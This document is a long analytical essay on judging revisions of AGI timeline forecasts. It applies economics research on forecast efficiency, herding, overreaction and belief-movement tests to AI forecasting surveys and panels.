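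This is consistent with the finding that bold forecasts beat herding ones, because a bold forecast can be only slightly beyond the consensus. Both results would make sense if moderate departures should get a high weight and very large ones a low weight. A single straight line would average over that difference, so it would be risky to apply a slope of 0.6, estimated mostly from small departures, to someone who has moved from 2040 to 2027.

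### From earnings to AI dates

The analysts in Kim and colleagues' sample each covered about 18 companies. Companies report results four times a year, so each analyst had roughly 70 chances a year to check a forecast against the outcome. AGI forecasters have had no such chance on their main question. Michel and Pandes cite research showing that people are especially overconfident when tasks are difficult and when they lack prompt, clear feedback. Both conditions apply to forecasting AGI dates.

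Success on short-range questions may help a forecaster less than one would hope. Michel and Pandes describe a study by Hilary and Menzly in which analysts who had just made a short run of accurate predictions moved further from the consensus and were less accurate than expected for their skill. Someone who has correctly predicted a few AI benchmark results could make the same mistake about AGI.

These are reasons to expect a lower slope for AGI dates than for earnings. But surveys of AI researchers can be two years old, while an earnings consensus mostly contains forecasts from the past few months. An older consensus leaves more for a reviser to correct, which would raise the slope. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so we can't assume the earnings slope applies to AGI dates.

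AI forecasts can also differ in how they define AGI, whereas an analyst's forecast and the consensus usually refer to the same published number. A reviser may forecast 2032 for one definition of AGI while the consensus is 2040 for a more demanding one. If half of that eight-year gap comes from the definitions, the real disagreement is only four years. A slope of 0.6 would then move the consensus date to about 2037.6 instead of 2035.2.

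Each AI milestone arrives only once, so a dataset of 50 revisions to forecasts of the same milestone contains only one outcome. Suppose 50 forecasters all move from 2040 to 2032 while the consensus stays at 2040. If AGI arrives in 2031, every revision has a distance of −8 years and an outcome of −9 years relative to the consensus, which implies a slope of about 1.1. If AGI arrives in 2045 instead, the same revisions imply a slope of about −0.6.

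Using several milestones helps, but it can introduce a bias towards early forecasts. Someone checking the record in 2035 can calculate date errors only for milestones that AI has reached by then. Early forecasts tend to look good on those milestones, and the calculation leaves out the ones that are running late.

Probabilities for a fixed deadline avoid this bias. If the consensus gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2035 and a reviser gives it 60%, anyone can score both forecasts when the deadline passes, whether or not AGI has arrived. The regression works the same way, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. A slope of 0.6 would combine those two forecasts into 48%. Estimating that slope would still take many questions with separate outcomes.

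## Do forecasters revise by too little or too much?

Individual professional economic forecasters tend to revise too much, while their average forecast moves too little. A forecaster who revises early may therefore be right about where the consensus is heading but still revise too far. The best evidence comes from variables such as inflation, whose outcomes are known every quarter, so applying it to AGI timelines requires some caution.

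### Why nobody can predict a rational revision

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but expects that a report due next month will, on average, move her to 50%. She has reason to say 50% now, because her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. A forecast of 40% would be right if the report were equally likely to move her to 60% or 20%, even though she would know that she was going to revise by 20 points.

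The average of a forecaster's possible future estimates has to equal his current estimate, but a revision in one direction can be more likely than a revision in the other. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. There is a 5% chance that a breakthrough next month will raise his estimate to 67%, and otherwise it will fall to 7%. The average is still 10%, but he will probably revise downwards, and he could do so for many months in a row without making a mistake.

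Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when it was made. Weak efficiency requires only that the forecast makes full use of the information in past forecasts, in which case past revisions should not be correlated with later revisions or errors. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, forecasters are absorbing news gradually. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions.

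The part of the test that compares revisions with each other doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it is one of the few tests anyone can run on AGI forecasts before AGI arrives.

### The consensus lags behind the news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, asked whether a change in the consensus predicts the error that remains after it. Their regression is

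outcome − new consensus = *a* + *b* × (new consensus − old consensus) + error

If *b* is zero, the revision says nothing about the remaining error. A positive *b* means that the consensus moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative *b* means that it overshot. (The earnings regression in the previous section used one analyst's distance from the consensus, so its slope has a different meaning.)

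They also derived the expected slope if forecasters update only occasionally. In this model, each forecaster has a probability *λ* of learning nothing new in a given quarter and otherwise catches up completely. The new consensus is then (1 − *λ*) times the fully informed forecast plus *λ* times the old consensus, which implies a slope of *λ*/(1 − *λ*).

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports a slope of 1.2 for US inflation. That makes *λ* about 0.55, so forecasters update every 2.2 quarters on average, which matches the six to seven months that Coibion and Gorodnichenko report.

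At this rate of updating, the consensus on AI timelines would respond to news quite slowly. If news justifies moving the date from 2040 to 2030, the consensus reaches about 2035.5 after one quarter, 2033 after two and 2031.6 after three. Each revision goes in the same direction as the last, which is the pattern Nordhaus found. Anyone who moved straight to 2030 would have correctly predicted three revisions of the consensus.

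A second model leads to the same regression. In it, everyone updates constantly, but each person's evidence is noisy, so they sensibly move only part of the way. A slope of 1.2 then means that forecasters give new information less than half the weight they would if everyone could see it clearly. The slope alone therefore can't show whether a consensus is slow because its forecasts are stale or because its members are cautious. Coibion and Gorodnichenko favour the noisy-evidence model for professionals because the slope differs between variables roughly as that model predicts.

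The lag also depends on how dramatic the news is. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the average forecast's error took between six months and a year to halve after an economic shock. But they later found no important lag shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a smaller lag than usual a few quarters into a recession. AI forecasters would have found METR's report on Anthropic hard to miss, so the consensus among active forecasters may have adjusted quickly, but a survey that hasn't been rerun since the report won't reflect it.

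### Individuals go too far

Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on individual forecasters. They used 22 series of forecasts, all made about a year ahead, from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey of financial institutions. Each survey has around 40 participants at a time. The table shows six of the series.

| Forecast | Slope for the consensus | Slope for individuals |
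|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The consensus slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and the individual slope was negative in 14. Twelve of those negative slopes were statistically significant, four of them only at the lenient 10% level. So individual overreaction is common but far from universal. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, even individual forecasters revised too little.

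Noise can also produce a negative slope. If a forecaster's real view is 2035 but she carelessly writes 2030, her revision is five years too large and her error has the opposite sign. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions of the forecast for one quarter with errors in the forecast for another, and the slopes were still negative. For a reader of AI timelines, the cause hardly matters, because both overreaction and noise are reasons to give a revision less weight. The noise is probably larger in AGI forecasts, because answers depend so much on how the question is worded.

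How far ahead people forecast may also matter. Bordalo and colleagues cite research in which analysts underreact when forecasting a company's earnings one year ahead but overreact when forecasting its long-term growth. Even the consensus overreacts for long-term growth, since upward revisions tend to precede disappointment. Forecasting AGI dates seems more like forecasting long-term growth than next year's earnings, so I wouldn't assume that the AI consensus moves too slowly just because the inflation consensus does.

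### How both can be true

Suppose the consensus is 2050 and some news justifies moving to 2040. Half the forecasters see it, and they move 12 years instead of 10, to 2038. The other half miss it and stay at 2050, so the consensus moves only to 2044.

Everyone who revised has overshot by two years, but the consensus still needs to move another four. The slope for the consensus is 4/6, or 0.67. The slope for individuals is −2/12, or −0.17, as long as people who miss a piece of news are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Both slopes are close to those for industrial production. Bordalo and colleagues explain their results in much the same way: each forecaster overreacts to the news they have seen and doesn't react at all to news that only others have seen.

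The overreaction even makes the consensus more accurate here, because the consensus would have moved only to 2045 if the informed half had revised by exactly the right amount. A reader who knew all this would start at the old consensus of 2050 and move ten twelfths of the way to the revisers' date.

Taipliadis offers a different explanation in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors* (2024, revised for a 2026 conference). He argues that analysts underrate public news because everyone has it, and overrate private news because it seems exclusive. Averaging many analysts' forecasts cancels most of the overreaction to private news, so the consensus mainly shows the underreaction to public news.

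To test this, Taipliadis split each revision of a company revenue forecast into three parts. He first estimated a "rational consensus", the forecast of someone who sees only public news and reacts to it correctly. If a forecaster moves her AI timeline from 2045 to 2036 while the rational consensus moves from 2042 to 2040, three years of her nine-year revision correct her earlier distance from the rational consensus, two follow the public news, and four take her beyond the rational consensus. Taipliadis attributes this last part to private signals.

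When news justified raising a forecast by 1%, the average analyst raised it by 0.97% if the news was public and 1.08% if it was private. Those errors are small compared with Bordalo and colleagues' estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should. Correcting for a 50% overreaction would shrink a 12-year revision to 8 years, while correcting for an 8% overreaction would shrink it only to about 11.

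If Taipliadis is right, a revision based on conversations with an AI company's employees needs a larger discount than one based on a published measurement. But the part of a revision he calls "private" is whatever the estimated rational consensus doesn't explain, so it also includes any disagreement about what the public news means.

### Doubts about a standard discount

The research doesn't support applying one correction to every revision. Taipliadis confirmed an earlier finding that the size of a revision alone poorly predicts errors outside the period used to estimate the slope. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* goes further and argues that, because the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee, forecasters don't keep making the same errors. That objection seems at least as strong for AI, where the methods and the speed of research have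 changed within a few years.

Some evidence, however, suggests that individuals revise too little. In *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, Fuhrer (2019) found that forecasters smooth their response to news and stay too close to their past forecasts, for every variable and horizon he examined. According to Bordalo and colleagues, he also found that forecasters above the consensus tend to revise downwards later, and those below it upwards. If AI forecasters do the same, someone whose forecast is eight years earlier than the consensus will probably move back towards it, however AI progresses in the meantime.

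The strength of the evidence may explain part of the disagreement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, a ten-year revision after one impressive product demonstration would need a heavy discount, while a revision after METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data might be too small.

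A large revision isn't a reliable sign of overreaction either. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) show that professionals change their inflation forecasts infrequently but by large amounts, which they explain partly by the fixed cost of making any revision. A forecaster who moves her timeline by ten years after a long silence may be catching up on two years of news, and the event that prompted her to publish may account for little of the change. Mowshowitz similarly thought that many of the November 2026 revisions were overdue.

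### Measuring how much a forecaster changes her mind

The regression needs outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a series of probabilities for the same yes-or-no question. They define two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

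On average, the amount a rational forecaster changes her beliefs equals the reduction in her uncertainty.

Two coin tosses show why. The chance that both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then to 100% or down to 0%, so the total movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, all of which is gone by the end.

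Now take a forecaster whose probability of AGI by some fixed date goes from 0.3 to 0.5, then to 0.2, then to 0.6.

| Step | Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| **Total** | | **0.29** | **−0.03** | **0.32** |

She has changed her mind a great deal (her movement is 0.29), but she is less sure than when she started (her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24).

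In the last column, the excess movement when a probability moves from *p* to *p*′ is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). This is positive if the forecaster moves towards 50%, negative if she moves away from it, and zero if she starts there. Since a rational forecaster expects *p*′ to equal *p* on average, her average excess is zero. The test therefore detects people who repeatedly take confident positions and then retreat from them.

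One path like this proves nothing, because a rational forecaster can receive a run of contradictory evidence. If she starts at 30%, her expected total movement is 0.21, and there is at most a 5% chance that it will ever exceed 20 times that, or 4.2. A total of 0.29 is far below that limit. The limit is cautious, and Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter ones for a forecaster who starts at 50%, but a firm conclusion usually requires many paths. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the averaged version of the test on any dataset whose total movement is below 3.

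They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events in the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. These forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market showed no such excess after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

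### Small steps and good forecasters

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used data from the same tournament to study how forecasters' revision habits relate to their accuracy. They followed 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions over four years. To avoid circular results, they measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

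The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Their average Brier score was 0.146, compared with 0.216 for people who made large, infrequent ones. (Both figures are half the published scores, which use a scale from 0 to 2.) Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and typically moved 11 percentage points at a time, while the average person in the main sample made two and moved 20 points.

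Forecasters who revised in small steps had an advantage mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Their advantage doesn't mean that people should revise less. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecast as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger, smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, and revisions 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% better. Frequent updaters, by contrast, started out no better than others but improved more as the question went on.

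Poor first forecasts could explain why the same tournament shows too much movement by one test and slightly too little revision by another. Suppose someone starts at 90% when the evidence supports 50%, and later moves to 60%. His 30-point move towards 50% gives him an excess movement of 0.24, but he should have moved another ten points. Atanasov and colleagues also ran the movement test and found that only the people who made small revisions had about the right amount of movement.

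Nobody has a record of resolved AGI forecasts, so revision habits might help to identify good forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using them this way for questions that resolve far in the future, but warn that the result may not hold where information arrives in a few large steps, as in drug trials. Information about AI seems to arrive in both small and large steps, since benchmark results come out every week but outsiders rarely examine a company's internal data. A forecaster who made one large revision in November 2026 may have been responding sensibly to one large piece of news.

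People who re-entered their previous forecast unchanged were slightly less accurate than others, but this difference disappeared among superforecasters. It therefore gives little reason to disregard someone who reads new evidence and reaffirms an old date.

### Why the median date slips

None of these tests works directly on the median year, the number AI forecasters most often publish. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, and she never changes her mind. The table shows what she would say at the start of four years if AGI has still not arrived.

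| Start of year | Median date | Chance by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Mid-2039 | 54% |
| 2027 | Mid-2040 | 51% |
| 2031 | Mid-2044 | 40% |
| 2036 | Mid-2049 | 23% |

Her median is always 13.5 years away, so it moves one year later for every year without AGI. By 2036 it has moved ten years later. A critic could accuse her of having been wrong ten times, but she has held the same opinion throughout, and no single year has brought an outcome she considered unlikely.

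Her probability of AGI by the end of 2040 also falls each year that AGI doesn't arrive, but her expected revision is still zero, as it should be for a rational forecaster. At the start of 2026, there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives during the year, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 95% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 51.2%. The weighted average is 53.7%, the probability she started with. This rule doesn't apply to her median, because each year without AGI moves it later and AGI's arrival ends the series of forecasts.

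Anyone who tests the record before AGI arrives will see only the downward steps, so they have to adjust the forecaster's old probability for the year without AGI, using the same rescaling that corrects any old forecast for its age. If she has learnt nothing else, her new probability should be 51.2%. If she says 60% instead, news or new reasoning has raised her forecast by about nine points, even though the published number rose by only six.

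Median years also have no natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious by itself, however much it swings, because the range of possible outcomes may be wide enough to justify the movement. The same problem applies to medians. A forecaster who moves from 2030 to 2045 and back may be overreacting, or may have a distribution so flat that modest news shifts its median by 15 years. We can tell which only from the full distribution, or at least from the chance of arrival by a fixed date.

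### What the AI series can and cannot test

The AI Impacts surveys look like a consensus that updates slowly. The expected wait for HLMI got shorter in all three revisions, and by more than the predicted arrival dates suggest. Slow absorption of news would produce this pattern, but so would three separate batches of surprising news. With only three revisions, made by different groups of respondents, Nordhaus's test can't show which explanation is right.

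Kokotajlo and Lifland have each published more revisions, and theirs reversed direction twice, which looks less like slow absorption of evidence. Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later between April 2025 and January 2026. Ordinary slippage explains little of that, since the forecaster in the table would have slipped by nine months over the same period. The reversal in early 2026 could mean that he had overreacted in 2025 or that the evidence changed direction. Testing this would require his probabilities for the same milestone by the same date at each revision, but his milestone has changed several times.

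Metaculus offers better material, because it has many AI questions with fixed deadlines and a dated history of the community's probability for each. A researcher could use these histories to check whether probabilities tend to keep moving in the same direction or move back towards 50%, although the people forecasting change over time. The AGI questions ask for a date, so the researcher would first have to convert each day's distribution into a probability of arrival by a fixed year.

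The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the best source for studying how individuals revise their forecasts, because it asks the same people again. So far it has only one revision per person on AI's impact by 2040, and testing whether revisions predict later revisions requires at least two. The institute could already check whether people far from the panel's average moved back towards it, but noise in their first answers would produce some of that movement.

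Even a large panel may not supply enough evidence. A ten-point revision adds 0.01 to total movement, so reaching Augenblick and Rabin's minimum of 3 takes 300 such revisions. A few hundred panellists could make that many in a single wave, but if most of them moved because of the same METR report, their revisions would be closer to one test than to 300 independent ones.

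## Do forecasters copy one another or exaggerate their differences?

Forecasters do both, depending on what they stand to gain. Stock analysts mostly exaggerate how much they differ from the consensus when they forecast earnings, while people who forecast share prices seem to stay too close to one another. No study appears to have measured either habit in forecasts of AI timelines, although AI forecasters have reasons to do both.

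A reader would have to correct for herding and exaggeration in opposite directions. Suppose the consensus is 2040 and a forecaster's evidence points to 2032. If she herds, she might publish 2035, and the reader would need to move her date earlier, away from the consensus. If she exaggerates, she might publish 2028, and the reader would need to move it later, toward the consensus.

### When copying is rational

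People may rationally copy others when they can see what others decided but not why. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in 1992, as Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) explain in *Do German security analysts herd?* Such copying can lead to an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence and follow those who went before.

Suppose forecasters announce in turn whether they expect AGI before or after 2035. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer two-thirds of the time.

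1. The first forecaster's evidence points to "before", so she says "before".
2. The second forecaster's evidence agrees, so he also says "before". (If it had disagreed, the two pieces would have cancelled out, and we can assume he would have followed his own.)
3. The third forecaster's evidence points to "after". She can work out that the first two both had evidence for "before", which outweighs hers by two to one, so she says "before".
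4. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have said "before" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and says "before" too, as does everyone after him.

All 100 people agree, but their announcements reflect only two people's evidence. In this set-up, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If everyone had voted on their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 1,000.

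*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) notes that full cascades rarely happen with earnings forecasts, because earnings can take any value. The third forecaster could adjust her number slightly, and the others could infer her evidence from the difference. The same should be true of people who publish a median year for AGI. A cascade is more likely in conversations where people say only whether their timelines are "short" or "long".

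### Protecting a reputation

People may also copy others to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) are the usual source for this idea, known as reputational herding.

Suppose good forecasters all read the evidence in the same way, while bad ones in effect toss a coin. An employer has two forecasters, thinks each is equally likely to be good or bad, and can't check the outcome yet. If both report honestly and agree, the chance that the second is good rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. A second forecaster whose evidence points the other way can therefore protect her reputation by agreeing with the first. This incentive lasts until the employer can check the outcome, and for AGI that may take decades.

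Concern for reputation can also push forecasters away from the consensus. Naujoks and colleagues describe a model by Prendergast and Stole (1996) in which junior managers exaggerate their private information to seem talented, then move towards the consensus once they have a reputation to lose. But they cite evidence that less experienced analysts herd more, because employers punish them more severely for bold forecasts that turn out badly. Experience made no clear difference in their own German data, so seniority is a weak guide to whether a forecaster is likely to exaggerate or herd.

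### Why stand out?

A forecaster who agrees with everyone else gets little attention for being right. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models a market in which occasional users of forecasts choose whoever did best in the previous period, so forecasters' pay depends partly on publicity. As a result, economists in the model publish different forecasts even when their expectations are identical.

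Suppose 100 economists believe that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2040, and a 30% chance of arriving later. Those who name the right period will share a prize. If everyone names 2031 to 2040, each has a 50% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize. The first to switch to "by 2030" would have a 20% chance of winning all of it, so people keep switching until 20 say "by 2030", 50 say "2031 to 2040" and 30 say "later". Each can then expect 1% of the prize on average, and nobody gains by switching.

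None of these economists is convinced AGI will arrive by 2030, though a reader might conclude that a fifth of them are. The group is still informative because the spread of its answers matches what each member believes. In a 1997 version of the paper, Laster and colleagues report that the consensus beat virtually every forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a substantial amount. The size of these departures varied by industry as the model predicted.

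Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied similar incentives in forecasting contests. Exaggeration in a contest can even make the average forecast more accurate. When forecasters share much of their evidence, an average of honest forecasts counts the shared evidence many times, and exaggeration gives each person's private evidence more influence.

### Agreement without copying

Forecasts can cluster even if nobody has looked at anyone else's. *Experts' earning forecasts* compares the size of analysts' disagreements with the size of their errors. For large US companies, the errors were about ten times as large as the disagreements, and in Europe about seven times. The paper treats this as strong evidence of herding, arguing that information good enough to make everyone agree should also have made them accurate.

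But shared evidence can be clear and misleading at the same time. Suppose 100 forecasters independently read the same benchmark report, which overstates how useful AI is at work, and all of them give dates between 2029 and 2031. If AGI arrives in 2040, their errors are at least nine times as large as their typical disagreement, though nobody copied anyone. (The next section covers how to correct for shared evidence.)

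Tests that follow forecasters over time can also find herding among people who pay no attention to one another, as Clements (2018) shows in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*. Suppose a forecaster's real estimate is 2038, close to the consensus of 2039, but she carelessly writes 2032 one quarter and 2038 the next. She appears to have moved towards the consensus, although she has only corrected a mistake. Someone who updates once a year can also appear to herd, because the consensus reflects news she hasn't yet seen, and she will tend to move towards it when she catches up.

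Clements applied the tests to US forecasts of inflation and economic growth from 1981 to 2013. He concluded that the pattern of results didn't support herding, and that forecasters differed mainly because of individual noise or private information.

### A test that allows for shared evidence

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test that still works when analysts have similar information or when a surprise affects every company at once. It assumes that an honest best estimate should be equally likely to be too high or too low. This should hold however far the estimate is from the consensus, because the forecaster could see the consensus when she made it.

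The forecaster in the earlier example has evidence that points to 2032, while the consensus is 2040. If she publishes 2032, AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after her date. If she herds and publishes 2035, it will arrive before her date more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes 2028, it will arrive after her date more than half the time, on the same side as the consensus.

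To apply the test to earnings, researchers calculate what share of the forecasts above the consensus were higher than actual earnings, and what share of those below the consensus were lower than actual earnings. The test statistic, *S*, is the average of the two shares. A value below 0.5 indicates herding, a value above 0.5 indicates exaggeration, and 0.5 indicates neither.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that US analysts exaggerate their differences, systematically overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues then applied the same test to 77,279 forecasts of German companies' annual earnings.

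| Forecasts for | Above the consensus and too high | Below the consensus and too low | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2005 | 61.7% | 54.9% | 0.583 |
| 1998 | 86.0% | 18.5% | 0.523 |
| 2004 | 47.1% | 72.8% | 0.599 |

The 1998 row shows why the test averages the two shares. About 83% of forecasts that year were too high, which would look like extreme exaggeration if we considered only forecasts above the consensus and extreme herding if we considered only those below it. Because the general optimism pushes the two shares in opposite directions, averaging largely cancels it out. *S* was above 0.5 in every year of the German data.

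German analysts exaggerated more when they had more competition. *S* was 0.564 for companies with up to 20 analysts and 0.610 for those with more than 45. This is consistent with analysts trying to stand out, but Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite in the United States.

Researchers can't infer anyone's motive from *S*, because careless errors and overconfidence both push it above 0.5. Careless errors can also make individual forecasters seem to overreact to news.

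### Too much weight on private information

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, measured how often analysts copy one another or exaggerate their differences, and by how much. They used about 1.4 million forecasts of US companies' quarterly earnings from 1985 to 2001, and tested whether an analyst's distance from the consensus predicted her error.

On average, 19% of the distance was excess, which corresponds to a slope of 0.81 in the earlier earnings regression. So analysts exaggerated, but their departures still deserved most of the weight. (The figure covers all forecasts, including first forecasts as well as revisions, and the consensus gives more weight to recent forecasts.)

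The average hides a large difference between good and bad news.

| | Forecasts above the consensus | Forecasts below the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Share that overshot | 67.4% | 41.2% |
| Excess distance | 75% | −14% |
| Implied slope | 0.25 | 1.14 |

Leaving aside any steady bias, when an analyst was 10 cents above the consensus, the best guess was only 2.5 cents above it, but when she was 10 cents below, the best guess was 11.4 cents below. Across all forecasts, 50.6% overshot, which Chen and Jiang consider negligibly different from half in economic terms. A pooled test can therefore look almost neutral when people exaggerate in one direction and hold back in the other.

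Chen and Jiang attribute this more to incentives than to honest mistakes. Analysts favoured good news more if their employers would later help the company sell its securities. They also gave more excess weight to their private information on heavily traded shares, where a striking forecast can generate more commission.

To separate incentives from overconfidence, Chen and Jiang measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast would have moved the consensus towards the actual result, which doesn't depend on whether she exaggerates. Among analysts with similar track records, the less able exaggerated more. Chen and Jiang take this to suggest that weaker analysts know they are weak and gamble on standing out. Analysts with better track records also exaggerated more than others of similar ability, which either incentives or overconfidence could explain.

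More able analysts also tended to be further from the consensus, so distance alone is a poor sign of exaggeration. Suppose the consensus is 2040. One forecaster has evidence for 2030 but herds and says 2032. Another has evidence for 2038 but exaggerates and says 2035. The first forecast is further from the consensus, but only the second should be moved closer to it.

### Detecting herds over time

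Not all forecasters exaggerate. Keppo and Satopää (2024), in *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data*, developed a method for analysing repeated forecasts of a changing quantity, such as a share price. They assume that each forecaster tries to minimise a weighted combination of her own error and her distance from what others say, and they estimate the weights from the forecasts. In the model, forecasters can receive overlapping information, so some agreement is expected even if nobody herds.

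Research on surveys of share price forecasts found that forecasters gave 37% weight to agreeing with one another. Suppose a forecaster's own best estimate for AGI is 2030 and she expects everyone else to say 2040. If she gave 37% weight to agreement and the rest to her own estimate, and minimized the weighted squared distances from the two dates, she would publish a date of about 2033.7. Herding fell substantially during the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and rose again afterwards, so a correction for herding estimated in quiet times might be wrong after dramatic news.

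This estimate depends on how well the model describes what forecasters know. If they share more evidence than the model allows for, agreement that comes from that evidence could look like a wish to agree.

According to *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, experts who herd give central estimates that are too similar and distributions that are too wide. An expert's wide range of AGI dates could therefore come partly from a wish not to stray too far from any other forecaster. The paper also finds that full distributions reveal more than single numbers about what forecasters really believe, which is another reason to ask for distributions.

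Stock analysts appear to herd in their recommendations too. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. Investors seem to assume that an analyst needs a good reason to break with the group. Since analysts also appear to exaggerate their differences in earnings forecasts, it would be unwise to assume that AI forecasters must do one or the other.

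### What happens when people can see other forecasts

Da and Huang studied how seeing other people's forecasts affected users of Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast company earnings. The site logged which pages users opened, so the researchers could tell who had looked at others' forecasts before making their own. Those who had looked gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate.

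For example, suppose three people have private estimates of 2028, 2042 and 2050 for a milestone that arrives in 2040. If they can see earlier forecasts, each publishes the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of those forecasts.

| Forecaster | Without seeing others | After seeing others |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2028 | 2028 |
| Second | 2042 | 2035 |
| Third | 2050 | About 2041 |
| **Average forecast** | **2040** | **About 2035** |
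| **Average individual miss** | **8 years** | **About 6 years** |

The first forecaster's mistake now affects all three dates, because her estimate has 62.5% of the weight in the average instead of a third. Da and Huang found a similar effect on Estimize, where early errors by influential users carried over into the final consensus.

People who choose to look at other forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize in 2015. They hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users on randomly chosen stocks. The consensus of these "blind" forecasts was significantly more accurate than a consensus of matched forecasts from users who could see the others. In the pilot, blind users could revise their forecasts after the others' were revealed. The blind consensus beat the revised one on 10 of 13 stocks, lost on two and tied on one. Thirteen stocks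 is a very small sample, but Estimize found the results convincing enough to hide the consensus from users until they had made a forecast.

A reader who relies on a single forecaster, though, benefits if that forecaster has seen the others' forecasts. In Da and Huang's model, if each person gives the right weight to everyone before them, the last forecast equals the average of all the private estimates. That forecast then reflects all the evidence, so a reader should follow it and ignore the consensus.

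The benefit of copying also depends on how many others are copying. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* describes a mathematical model in which some people gather their own information and others follow the majority of the people they can observe. In the model, copiers do better than information gatherers when copying is rare. For example, if 11 people each independently have a 55% chance of being right, their majority is right about 63% of the time. If most of the 11 are copiers, their majority reflects far less evidence.

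### The pressures on AI forecasters

AI forecasters can easily see what others think. Metaculus publishes its users' combined forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes results between waves of its panel, so panellists can read the group's earlier answers before giving new ones. Many of the best-known forecasters also know one another. Lifland moved his date partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines, and an outsider can't tell whether he learnt something from their arguments or just came to find their dates normal.

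Forecasters also have reasons to exaggerate. In Laster and colleagues' model, publicity goes to forecasters who turn out to be right. But someone who predicts AGI by 2028 can get attention years before anyone can check the date, so the fear of being wrong restrains them less. An employee of an AI company may also have a commercial reason to give an early date, much as analysts had reasons to favour good news about their employers' clients.

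The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence against a large effect of employment on forecasts. In the first three waves of its survey, it compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at five of the leading AI companies, so a bias among those 20 could be hard to see in the group's median. People may also exaggerate less in a survey than in an interview that names them.

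### When a panel judges its own forecasts

Some questions give people a legitimate reason to think about one another's views. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 to its panel (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each best matched reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%.

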